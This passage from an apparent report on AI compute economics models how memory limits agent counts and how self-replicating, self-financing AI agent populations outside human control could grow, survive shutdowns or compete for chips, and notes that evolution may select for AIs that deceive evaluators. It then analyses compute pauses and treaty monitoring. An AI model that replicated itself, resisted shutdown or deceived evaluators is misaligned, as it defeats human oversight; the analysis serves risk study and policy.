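Epoch AI has also used memory to estimate the number of agents directly. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, took projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory between 2025 and 2027, calculated how many GB300s that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the resulting range as 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones. The original FLOP count of 25 copies per H100-equivalent would give about 1.3 billion copies on the 53 million H100-equivalents projected for the end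 of 2026. Memory accounts for only part of the difference, because frontier models may also be much larger than the example model.

### Chips for different jobs

Wafer-scale chips are an extreme case. The WSE-3 keeps its memory on the same piece of silicon as its processors, which makes reading from memory very fast but leaves room for only 44 GB. Dean lists a bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s, about 5,800 times an H100's, and a cost of $2–3 million. At $2.5 million, one WSE-3 costs as much as about 62 H100s at Dean's price of $40,000 each, and has about 90 times their combined bandwidth but less than a hundredth of their combined memory.

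Such a chip is good at running a few copies very fast. The newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, nearly 19 times the speed in the running example. Whether this is worthwhile for research depends on how much speed matters relative to the number of copies. Suppose five wafers ran the 200-billion-parameter model at 750 tokens a second. They would have 20 GB of memory left, enough for two copies with 10 GB contexts. At λ = 0.6, those two copies would contribute as much research as about 260 ordinary ones. But the five wafers cost as much as roughly 310 H100s, which could run about 1,700 ordinary copies. Wafers would compare better if contexts were small, or if duplicated effort were a bigger problem than λ = 0.6 implies.

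Operators can also use different chips for the two stages of a request. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, which processes many tokens each time it reads the weights. Memory bandwidth usually limits decoding, which reads the weights and stored contexts for each new token. If the same chips do both, one resource is often idle while the other is busy. Many systems therefore send prompts to one group of chips and pass the stored contexts to another group, which generates the answers.

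Nexithon Technologies describes a research system called TaiChi, whose developers found that running the two stages on separate chips works best when customers care most about writing speed, while running both on the same chips works best when they want the first token quickly. TaiChi combines the two approaches and served up to 40% more requests within its time limits than the best system that used only one.

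The value of a chip to a developer thus depends on what other chips the developer owns. Suppose a developer has 2,500 H100s and 1,000 GB300s, two groups that provide the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic. If experiments need only arithmetic, either group can run the same number of them. By the index, running agents on the GB300s and experiments on the H100s, rather than the reverse, allows ten times as many agents on long tasks and the same number of experiments. Takeoff models that divide a single stock of compute between experiments and agents cannot represent this choice, because the total is 5,000 H100-equivalents either way.

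### Dean's million fast copies

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 is unusual among takeoff models because it switches from arithmetic performance to memory bandwidth when it estimates how many AI researchers a developer can run. Its main projection is that by the end of 2027 a leading developer could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies, each at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second.

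Most of those copies run on a specialised chip that Dean expected developers to design with the help of AI. It would have the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s, the bandwidth of 200 and 17.8 TB of memory, at a cost of $600,000. Dean works out how many copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model it could run as follows:

- At 4-bit precision, the weights take up 5 TB.
- After another 1.8 TB for other uses, 11 TB is left for contexts.
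- Each copy has a context of 20,000 tokens, which takes up 25 GB, so 440 copies fit.
- Each step reads 16 TB at 720 TB/s, which gives 45 tokens a second per copy.

At the other extreme, ten chips could share one set of weights and serve only ten copies. Each step would then read 5.3 TB at 7,200 TB/s, and each copy would write about 1,350 tokens a second. Dean assumed the developer would choose a setup between these two extremes.

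The headline of a million copies at 500 words a second is more optimistic than Dean's detailed forecast of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. Since 500 words is about 670 tokens, the million copies would write 2.6 times as much text.

Dean's calculation also leaves out the arithmetic the chips must do. One can check whether they could do it by assuming two FLOP per parameter per token. The table assumes that peak speed doubles each time precision halves.

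| 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Parameters | Share of 8-bit peak needed | Share of 4-bit peak needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | 173% | 86% |
| Second quarter | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | 193% | 97% |
| Third quarter | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | 113% | 56% |
| Fourth quarter | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | 52% | 26% |

The figures for the first half of the year are not realistic, because even with 4-bit arithmetic throughout, the chips would have to run at nearly their full theoretical speed. At 40% utilisation, they could run about 140,000 copies in the first quarter, rather than 300,000, with each copy working at the same speed. The forecast for the fourth quarter is feasible with 4-bit arithmetic, because the model is much smaller by then.

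Counting by bandwidth alone therefore gives too many copies here, the opposite of the error in the running example. Dean's chip has twice as much bandwidth relative to its arithmetic as an H100, so arithmetic becomes the scarcer resource. Bandwidth could again be the limit for a developer that had to run its AI researchers on GB300s, which have about 3.2 TB/s per H100-equivalent of arithmetic, less than half the 7.2 TB/s Dean assumed.

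### The case for counting FLOP

Despite these problems, FLOP/s may be good enough for many takeoff models. If bandwidth and arithmetic grow together, a FLOP count is wrong by a constant factor, which in Ord's equation changes only the date of an explosion. At λ = 0.5, the explosion takes about 2.1 times as long to arrive with 5.5 million copies as with 25 million. This error disappears if the modeller sets the initial speed of progress from observation, because the observed speed already reflects how many copies real chips can run.

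In older data, memory bandwidth grew more slowly than arithmetic speed. Hardware research that ALLPCB reproduces found that the arithmetic speed of individual chips doubled about every 2.3 years, but their memory bandwidth doubled only every 4.1 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed would grow about 20-fold in ten years and bandwidth only about fivefold. Engineers call this growing gap the memory wall.

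In a series published in March 2026, Epoch AI estimated the total memory bandwidth of AI chips by multiplying the number of each type shipped by that type's bandwidth. The total, which excludes Cerebras chips, was between 68 and 75 million TB/s and had grown 4.0 to 4.5-fold a year, while total arithmetic capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's count. A total of 70 million TB/s is the bandwidth of about 21 million H100s, and by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold chips with the arithmetic capacity of about 20 million H100s. The average AI chip therefore has about as much bandwidth relative to its arithmetic capacity as an H100.

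Epoch AI therefore expects token capacity to grow about as fast as arithmetic throughput if models and requests stay the same size. Bandwidth may be the limit today, but arithmetic throughput will eventually become the limit if bandwidth keeps growing faster.

Software can also reduce the demand on memory, often by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. Kimi K2.6 stores its context in compressed form, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic needed to use the context but greatly reduces the data to be read. Dean's April 2025 forecast, for a model ten times as large, allows 1.25 MB per token of context, 36 times what Kimi K2.6 needs. Operators can also use idle arithmetic capacity during decoding to process the next prompts, a method known as chunked prefill.

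Another option is to keep an agent's context outside the chips' memory while the agent is waiting, though the context still has to be in fast memory while the agent is writing. WEKA and Nebius tested this on a server with eight B300s and 512 active coding sessions. Nexithon Technologies reports that storing contexts on fast solid-state drives raised output 3.7-fold. Without the drives, 60% of the prefill work was reprocessing contexts that the system had discarded. WEKA sells storage, so it has an interest in the result.

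This defence's weak point is its assumption that requests stay the same length. In the running example, with contexts as compact as Kimi K2.6's, 27,000 tokens take up just under 1 GB and eight H100s can run 200 copies. If agents move on to longer projects and need 262,000 tokens, the number falls by three-quarters, to 47, even though the chips' computing power is unchanged. Better compression could reverse the loss, unless developers use the freed memory to give each agent a longer context.

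## Compute limits on self-replicating populations

Takeoff models usually start with a developer that already has a fleet of chips. A self-replicating population of agents has to find compute for each new member, so a hardware shortage can prevent it from growing at all. Crawley and Tanaka left hardware scarcity out of their toy model to isolate the advantage of working together, but it is easy to add scarcity to their equations.

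### Why collaboration creates a threshold

A unit in the model may run many copies, because a controller and the subagents it directs count as one unit if they act as one system.

Suppose first that the units work alone. In each interval of length τ, every unit makes one attempt to add others. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ units on average. Over the same interval, a fraction μ of the existing units drops out. The population then follows

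τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Additions and losses are both proportional to N, so a population of ten units grows or shrinks at the same percentage rate as one of ten thousand. The population grows if q is above μ/κ, whatever its size.

In the collaborative version, all N units work on one shared attempt, and a success lets each of them add κ more:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The probability of success, p(N), now rises with group size N. A small group may succeed too rarely to replace its losses, while a large group of identical agents succeeds often enough to grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

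To get a formula for p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Searching one level deeper solves a fixed share of the cases that would otherwise fail, but it multiplies the work by a fixed factor. The probability of failure therefore falls as a power of the work done. If the work is proportional to the number of units,

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

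where p₀ is the success probability of a group of N₀ units and β measures the gain from collaboration.

In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, μ/κ is 0.20 and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the group reduces the probability of failure by only 2.4%, so 32 units succeed 12.2% of the time. Reaching the required 20% takes almost five doublings, which puts the threshold at about 463 units. If μ is 0.1 and κ is 0.5, a group of 16 loses 1.6 units per interval and adds 0.8 on average, so a laboratory that tested groups of up to 16 would see only decline. A group of 463 loses and adds about 46 units per interval.

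Growth just above the threshold is slow. With the same μ and κ, a population of 926, twice the threshold, grows by about 1% per interval. The success probability reaches 50% only at about 315 million units, more than the 33 to 171 million frontier agents that Epoch AI expects the hardware of 2025 to 2027 to support. Most of the acceleration in the example would therefore happen at population sizes where it is no longer sensible to assume abundant compute.

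The value of β is little more than a guess. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of exploiting known software flaws. They got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning each agent did. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold would be about 1,780 units if β were 0.025 and 88 if it were 0.069. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and the benchmark does not test whether a group can add members. Crawley and Tanaka propose that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measure how success changes.

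### Where compute enters the equation

The model assumes that κ is constant, which means that resources never run short, however large the population gets. It also assumes that all units have the same average compute budget at every population size, and that a group's useful work is proportional to its number of members.

Crawley and Tanaka relax the last of these assumptions. On a test of difficult web searches, the agents' total token output grew only as N^0.72. If useful work grows at the same rate, the threshold in the example rises from 463 to 1,714. On SEC-Bench Pro the exponent was 0.54, which would put the threshold at about 8,100 by the same formula. This correction applies only if β describes the gain from extra work. A β fitted directly to the success rates of different groups already includes any wasted effort, so correcting it would count the waste twice.

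The assumption about budgets matters for a similar reason, because a larger population helps only to the extent that it brings more compute. If a population splits a fixed amount of compute among more units, its total work does not increase. In the example, success then stays at 10% and no population is large enough to grow. If the average budget instead falls by about 18% each time the population doubles, total work grows as N^0.72 and the threshold is again 1,714.

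κ also depends on how much compute each unit needs, because the same resources support fewer units when each one needs more. If each unit needs 25% more compute, κ falls by a fifth, which raises μ/κ from 0.20 to 0.25 and the threshold from 463 to about 2,900.

Memory could make a much larger difference. In the earlier example, one chip ran 25 copies when only arithmetic was counted, but 5.5 when each copy also needed 10 GB of context. If a modeller had chosen κ = 0.5 from the first figure, with one copy per unit, the second figure would reduce κ to 0.11, and the population would need a success probability of 91% to replace its losses. Under the formula, reaching that probability would take more than 10^29 units, so in practice no population would grow. The correction is unnecessary if κ comes from observation, or if something other than compute limits the number of units a success can add.

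### A ceiling on resources

If resources become scarce, Crawley and Tanaka suggest replacing the constant κ with a function κ(N), but they do not choose one. The simplest option is a straight line:

κ(N) = κ(1 − N/S)

S is a resource ceiling, the population at which even a successful attempt adds nobody. The population then grows only if

p(N) × (1 − N/S) > μ/κ

The following results come from substituting the example's numbers into this condition. They extend the model and do not appear in Crawley and Tanaka's paper.

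| Resource ceiling S | Threshold for growth | Size at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no growth at any size | |
| 20,000 | 572 | 4,776 |
| 50,000 | 498 | about 15,900 |
| 100,000 | 479 | about 36,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 465 | about 462,000 |
| Unlimited | 463 | never |

With a ceiling of 20,000, populations below 572 die out and those between 572 and 4,776 grow. Populations that start above 4,776 shrink to that size. Growth stops at less than a quarter of the ceiling because a population has to keep replacing its losses, and each success adds fewer units as resources run short.

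A ceiling of 10,000 prevents growth even though it is more than 20 times the original threshold. Growth is closest to possible at about 1,100 units, which succeed 22.4% of the time. At that point scarcity has reduced κ by 11%, so growth requires a success rate of 22.5%. The smallest ceiling that allows any growth is about 10,300.

The difference between 10,000 and 10,300 is far too small for a toy model to predict. It also depends on the assumption that κ falls in a straight line, so that resources start to become scarce with the first units. If κ instead stayed constant until the population reached 10,000 and then dropped to zero, the threshold would still be 463 and the population would grow to 10,000. The outcome therefore depends on how early scarcity begins as well as how much compute exists in total.

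The supply of physical hardware would not by itself limit the population to anywhere near 20,000 copies. At 44 copies per eight H100s, 20,000 copies need about 3,600 chips, or 0.02% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. A ceiling of 20,000 would have to mean either that the population could use only a small fraction of that hardware, or that each unit counted runs a great many copies. The ceiling could also rise over time. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, in line with the world's AI compute, it would go from 10,000 to 10,300 in less than two weeks.

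### Averages and shared luck

All these thresholds describe average growth, which can be misleading when the whole population depends on a single attempt. With μ = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, a success multiplies the population by 1.4 and a failure multiplies it by 0.9. At 463 units, one attempt in five succeeds, and the average change is zero:

0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1

A population that has two successes and eight failures in ten intervals ends up at 1.4² × 0.9⁸ = 0.84 times its original size. The average across populations stays level only because a few lucky ones grow a great deal. A typical population needs a success probability of about 23.8% to hold its size, which takes around 1,900 units instead of 463. Independent attempts avoid this problem because good and bad luck largely cancel out in a big group.

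In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) build a model around shared risk. Instances of one AI system may run on the same infrastructure, so a single failure can affect all of them. When risk is shared in this way, natural selection favours the behaviour with the highest compounded growth in the long run, which is not necessarily the one with the highest average growth.

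Besides compute, Lo and Zhao's model limits people's capacity to restore AI systems after a failure. If people could restore 1,000 instances, for example, that would cover a whole population of 1,000 but only a tenth of a population of 10,000. This matters because they find that AI lineages can benefit from helping humans if humans preferentially restore the helpful ones. As the population grows, the reward for each instance shrinks, and it can eventually disappear if AI systems can keep growing without human help. The result is about which behaviour spreads, and it holds under assumptions about human responses that nobody has tested on real AI populations.

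### Populations that pay for their own compute

Agents that earn money face a different limit, because they can expand only while each new copy earns more than it costs. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, wrote that if a GPU costs $1 an hour and an AI can continuously earn $1 an hour, something like exponential growth begins. Segerie expected the number of AIs to level off eventually but did not calculate where.

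*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version of the break-even condition, in which expected revenue must cover inference, outside tools, cloud hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. Separately, for the population to persist, new instances must appear faster than existing ones can be shut down.

A simple model shows where growth would stop. Let each copy earn w dollars an hour and initially cost c dollars an hour to run. As the population rents more chips, the price rises, reaching twice its initial level when there are D copies. If the agents spend their whole surplus on expansion,

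dN/dt = gN[w − c(1 + N/D)]

where g is the number of new copies that each dollar of surplus pays for. Growth stops when a copy earns exactly what it costs:

N = D(w/c − 1)

If the first copies earn $1 an hour, the population levels off at 11.5D when each copy costs $0.08 an hour, the estimate from the FLOP count, and at about 1.8D when each costs $0.36, the estimate that allows for memory. The first copies' surplus differs much less, at $0.92 and $0.64 an hour, so a population's early growth would be a poor guide to its final size.

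The comparison also understates the effect of memory, because D counts copies rather than chips. If renting 100,000 chips doubles the price, that point comes at 2.5 million copies when each chip runs 25 copies, but at 550,000 when each runs 5.5. The final population is about 29 million in the first case and just under a million in the second.

| | Copy costs $0.08 an hour | Copy costs $0.36 an hour |
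|---|---|---|
| Final population | 11.5D | 1.8D |
| If other buyers double the initial rent | 5.3D | 0.4D |
| If income per copy also halves at D copies | 2.5D | 0.7D |

Nobody has estimated D, which depends on how strongly suppliers respond to higher prices. The table suggests that populations of more expensive copies are more exposed to the chip market. Doubling rents reduces the final population by about half if copies are cheap, but by more than three-quarters if they cost $0.36. Rents have moved by a factor of two within months.

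A constant income is probably the least realistic part of the model. The first agents would take the best-paid work, and later ones would compete for what was left. In the last row of the table, each copy's income falls to w/(1 + N/D), so when there are D copies, each earns half as much as the first one did. The final population at $0.08 is then less than a quarter of what it is with constant income.

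Shutdowns can go into the same equation. If it costs F dollars to set up a new copy and a fraction μ of copies disappears each hour, replacing them costs μF per copy-hour. The population grows from a small size only if

w − c > μF

For instance, a setup cost of $50 spread over an average lifetime of 100 hours comes to $0.50 an hour. For an agent that earns $1 an hour, this reduces the final population as much as a doubling of rents would. The two conditions that Qu and colleagues list separately are linked, because an agent with a larger surplus can pay to replace more lost copies.

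A self-financing population can need a minimum number of agents to cover its costs, even if they never collaborate. In the earlier example, a server cost $16 an hour even with a single copy on it. If each agent earned $1 an hour, a lone agent would lose $15 an hour, and the server would break even only with 16 agents. This threshold is higher for larger models. The weights of Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model need at least 63 H100s, which would cost $126 an hour.

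There is little evidence about what agents can earn. Qu and colleagues mention one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or $1.19 an hour before costs. They also cite a model that reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run, which would leave a surplus of $0.19 an hour. But one agent's income over one week is very weak evidence of what the thousandth agent using the same strategy would make.

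In April 2026, Qu and colleagues also cited a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, as a sign that agents still struggled to produce economically valuable work. That figure is already out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published that November, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. This makes an income above $1 an hour much more plausible, though the benchmark does not measure profit. Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive benchmark measures both an agent's revenue and its costs.

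### How large is large?

In 2024, when AI systems were much weaker and chips were easier to rent, METR analysed whether future AI agents operating outside human control could replicate on a large scale. It judged that there was no decisive barrier, but did not claim that agents existing at the time could do it.

Critics of this threat model doubted that such agents could get enough hardware. Some argued that even if the agents could earn money, it would be relatively easy to stop them from spending it on compute. The agents would also have far fewer chips than the leading developers, so they could not keep improving at the same pace unless the developers slowed down. Others agreed that the world could probably keep uncontrolled agents from using most of its chips, but thought that removing such a population completely might still be very hard.

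The two sides partly mean different things by "scale". One-thousandth of the AI compute running at the end of 2025 was about 16,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 88,000 copies of the example model at 5.5 copies per chip. That is a large population by most standards, but it would be running on less than 1% of the compute that OpenAI alone had at the time. A self-replicating population could therefore face no decisive barrier to reaching tens of thousands of copies and still be at a severe disadvantage in research.

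Another of the critics' arguments is that a bigger population is easier to notice and shut down. Crawley and Tanaka allow for this possibility by suggesting that μ, too, could depend on N. Suppose that losses rise in a straight line and are twice as high at 20,000 units as in a very small population:

μ(N) = μ(1 + N/20,000)

With their example's numbers and no resource limit, the threshold is about 570 and growth stops at about 7,400. A loss rate that rises with size therefore acts much like a resource ceiling. It barely changes the threshold for growth but greatly reduces the maximum population.

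### Competition for a fixed supply

If the total supply of compute is fixed, a population cannot keep growing, but its members can still compete for shares. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this competition. Each AI program designs its successors, and its fitness is the amount of compute people give them.

Harris tracks each program's share of the population, and total size cancels out of the calculation. For example, if two designs start with equal numbers, always produce successors like themselves, and multiply by 1.2 and 1.1 in each generation, the first makes up about 85% of the population after 20 generations. If scarcity halves both rates, to 0.6 and 0.55, the population collapses, but the first design still makes up about 85% of what is left. The model can therefore help to predict which AIs will use most of the available compute, but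 not how many AIs there will be.

In Harris's model, a program that gets a lot of compute may design poor successors, so more successful designs do not automatically take over. If fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of faithful copies, fitness converges on the highest reachable level. If deceiving human evaluators also gets a program more compute, evolution selects for deception along with real ability. Harris suggests that allocating compute by objective performance could reduce this risk.

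Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, ran an experiment with a fixed budget in a sandbox without network access. The replicators were tiny language models, most with far fewer than a million parameters. Each could write out its genome, a program that trained a new model to write out the same program. Any mistakes in writing it became mutations.

The main population had 100 places, and every model received 40 TFLOP of compute per generation. (One TFLOP is 10^12 operations.) Part of the budget, C, paid for the model's own training, and each offspring cost 1 TFLOP from the rest. A working model therefore had

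k = 40 − C

offspring, rounded down. The first model needed 15.6 TFLOP for training, which left enough for 24 offspring, but only two of them were exact copies. Most of the others did not work.

The first mutation to spread through the population increased training compute to 18.5 TFLOP, although one would expect a fixed budget to favour models that need less. Its carriers had only 21 offspring, but many more of these were accurate. A second mutation improved accuracy further and reduced training compute to 14.5 TFLOP, after which 21 of 25 offspring were exact copies. Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%.

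When Hintze selected only for low compute use, the population died out after generation 18. A mutant that barely trained its successor used so little compute that it filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, but its offspring could not replicate. This mutant would have scored highest in a population model that counts copies per unit of compute without checking whether the copies work.

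In a separate line of descent, Hintze selected for both low compute use and accuracy, which produced a more durable result. The compute needed per copy fell from 60 TFLOP to 0.0026 TFLOP, a factor of more than 20,000. The surviving models could do little except copy themselves, and they had lost the attention layer that lets a language model relate different parts of a text. A fixed supply of compute can therefore support a larger population if its members become simpler. But a much simpler agent would probably also earn less, or contribute less to a joint attempt, so needing less compute would not necessarily help the other kinds of population to grow.

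Reproducing a useful model takes far more compute. Hintze tried to reproduce Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 600 million parameters, by training a new model on text that the original had generated. Training on two billion tokens took about two days on an H200 GPU. The offspring copied the genome well, but on benchmarks it recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing. Training a hundred offspring on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one high-end gaming card.

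Copying a model's weights file avoids nearly all of this compute and produces an exact copy. A population that replicates this way, as Crawley and Tanaka's units can, uses its compute to run its members rather than train them. Exact copies also have no mutations for selection to act on. When Hintze let small models copy their own weights with random changes, many populations accumulated errors until they died out. Twelve others evolved a way to switch off the changes, then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving.

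## Estimates of what slowing compute would achieve

Governments and developers could slow AI progress by limiting the compute used to improve it. Published estimates of the resulting delay range from days to years. They vary with how strongly research progress depends on compute and with what happens to the chips that a pause or cap leaves unused.

### From a cap to a delay

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes AI progress with one equation. If F is the capability of the best model, C a developer's compute and x the share of it that goes to capability research, then

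dF/dt = φ(F) × (xC)^ε

The function φ(F) accounts for better models doing research faster. The exponent ε is the research elasticity, the percentage by which research speeds up when research compute rises by 1%. (Earlier, ε stood for the elasticity of chip supply, which is unrelated.) Halving research compute cuts the pace of research by 29% if ε is 0.5, as Gan assumes, and by 38% if it is 0.7, as the Gemini researcher's guess implies. If ε is 1, the cut is 50%.

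The delay also depends on how fast compute grows. Gan's scenario runs from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, while compute doubles every six months. Suppose the developer halves the share of compute it uses for research from the start. Gan's equation then gives these delays to the end of takeoff, provided φ is set so that full speed still takes 18 months:

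| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles every six months | 4.1 months | 5.4 months |
| Compute stays fixed | 7.5 months | 18 months |

When compute is growing, this cap causes a delay of at most six months, whatever the value of ε, because half of the developer's fleet is as large as the whole fleet was six months earlier.

### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee both that the monthly risk of losing control over AI will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months late. The limit on delay is included because a foreign rival might otherwise take the lead.

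The developer in the model divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later risk:

monthly hazard = (h + k × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world for a month, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger one. The numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% at full speed and about 40% under a strict system of risk assessment. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and infers that a month of safety research at the usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

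The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the total allowed. Reducing the hazard by that factor takes at least 17.2 months, even if every chip is used for safety research. The deadline allows 30 months, so no policy can meet both the hazard limit and the deadline if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan infers.

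Gan proposes that the developer spend a year putting all compute into safety research, then follow the original 18-month path a year late. Because compute will have quadrupled by then, the research that would have needed 50% of the fleet needs only 12.5%, and the rest can go to safety. This works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as inferred. At that level, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, but customers get no service for 30 months. If safety research is as productive as inferred, the initial safety-only period can be cut to 7.5 months, after which customers get 39% of the compute.

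The value of ε does not affect the replay, because the developer uses the same amount of research compute as it would have used a year earlier. The policy also depends less on stored compute than it appears to. If the fleet did not grow during the learning year and then grew as before, the replay would use 50% of the chips and leave 50% for safety. By Gan's equations, the required productivity would then rise from 0.69 to about 0.78. Customers would lose more, with their share in the cheaper version falling from 39% to about 10%.

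A bigger threat to the policy is that safety knowledge from early models may not apply to later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost during takeoff, the policy needs safety research to be 1.07 times as productive as inferred.

### Pauses while chips pile up

The replay requires a developer to use only an eighth of its enlarged fleet for capability research. A developer that goes back to using half the fleet makes up much of the lost time. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of takeoff by 5.2 months.

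That figure assumes that chip deliveries continue during the pause and the developer can use all the new chips as soon as the pause ends. The table applies Gan's equation to other assumptions, with ε = 0.5. All delays are relative to the 18-month takeoff at full speed.

| Path of compute | Delay without a pause | Delay with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | none | 5.2 months |
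| Same, but stored chips take a year to bring into full use | | 7.4 months |
| Stands still during the pause, then doubles every six months | | 12 months |
| Doubles every twelve months throughout | 4.5 months | 11.3 months |
| Never grows | 13.7 months | 25.7 months |

Halving the growth rate of compute, without any pause, achieves almost as much as a year-long pause that does not restrict chip production. Doing both achieves slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. Difficulty in using stored chips matters less, because even installing them gradually over a year adds only about two months.

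A higher ε makes a cap more effective but a pause less effective. If ε is 1, stored chips speed up later research so much that the 12-month pause delays the end of takeoff by only 2.8 months.

Stored compute can determine whether a pause makes AI safer. Gan finds that even if safety research achieves nothing, the 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer afterwards spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. If compute did not grow during the pause, that benefit would disappear. The pause would only add a year of exposure to the first model, raising the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 points.

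Gan's result assumes that the danger of each step depends on its size and not on its speed. Many people who worry about stored compute expect faster progress after a pause to be more dangerous. If sudden jumps are harder to control, the benefit of a pause could turn into a loss. The effect also depends on when the pause begins. A pause that begins in month 15, when the current model is already dangerous, raises the chance of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

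In the model, compute grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does. Real developers might order fewer chips during a pause because they would have less revenue to pay for them. Gan acknowledges that they might order more under a cap on the share of compute used for research, to recover their speed.

### An agreement that runs out of time

Stored compute causes a different problem when two countries pause together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same scenario but adds a second country six months behind the first. This follower does its own research and learns from the leader, which closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month. If only the leader pauses, the follower catches up in 12 months.

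Under the agreement, both countries stop capability research, so the gap between them stays the same. But their stocks of compute keep growing, so a follower that later breaks the agreement in secret has more to use. The longer the pause has lasted, the less time the leader has to notice and restart its own programme.

Gan combines this with a simple game. For each country, a successful pause is worth 2.5, an open race 1.0, and a secret advance that goes unanswered 3.2. A country caught in time ends up in the open race. Cheating is therefore unattractive if the chance of getting caught is at least 32%, since

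0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5

If monitoring produces m findings a month on average, the chance of catching a secret advance within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence requires m × w to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 0.056. The agreement therefore works only if a secret advance would take at least 6.9 months to catch up.

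| Month of the pause | Time a secret advance needs to catch up | Findings a month needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

In Gan's model, if compute doubles every six months, the countries stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring after month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. If compute doubled every three months, this would happen after month 10.9. Solving Gan's equations for compute that doubles once a year gives about month 42, after the planned end of the pause. If chip production stopped, the catch-up time would not shrink. An agreement that also limits new chips could therefore last much longer than one that limits only research.

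Restricting access to existing chips would also help. If inspectors could limit a secret programme to a quarter of the follower's compute, the follower's research would run at half speed. Since research capacity takes a year to double in this scenario, that would delay the date by 12 months. The pause would then be due to end before the secret programme could catch up.

The date is unreliable. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, and doubling the cost of monitoring makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the follower were six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, which also rules out an agreement. The game also treats overtaking as a decisive win, even though in the simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. The finding that response time shrinks is more robust, because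 it follows from any growth in the compute available to a secret programme.

### Slower compute growth and time horizons

The pacing models concern deliberate restraint during takeoff, but compute growth might also slow before then because developers run out of money or chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how this would affect METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

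Their model has two equations. The time horizon, Y, depends on effective training compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments:

Y = f(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ E^λ × A^(1−β)

C is training compute and E is experimental compute. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, time horizons grow at the rate

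s × (1 + λ/β) × g

where s is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, which in this model is possible only if s was constant. The growth of time horizons is then proportional to the growth of compute. If compute growth halves, time horizons that used to double every seven months will double every 14.

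A constant s also implies that, for models built with the same algorithms, time horizon plotted against training compute is a straight line with both axes logarithmic. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in compute. With adjustments for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons, and 95% after a correction for models trained on more or less data than was ideal for their size. The evidence is limited because the test covered only two families and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The lines also flattened slightly for the largest models.

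Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

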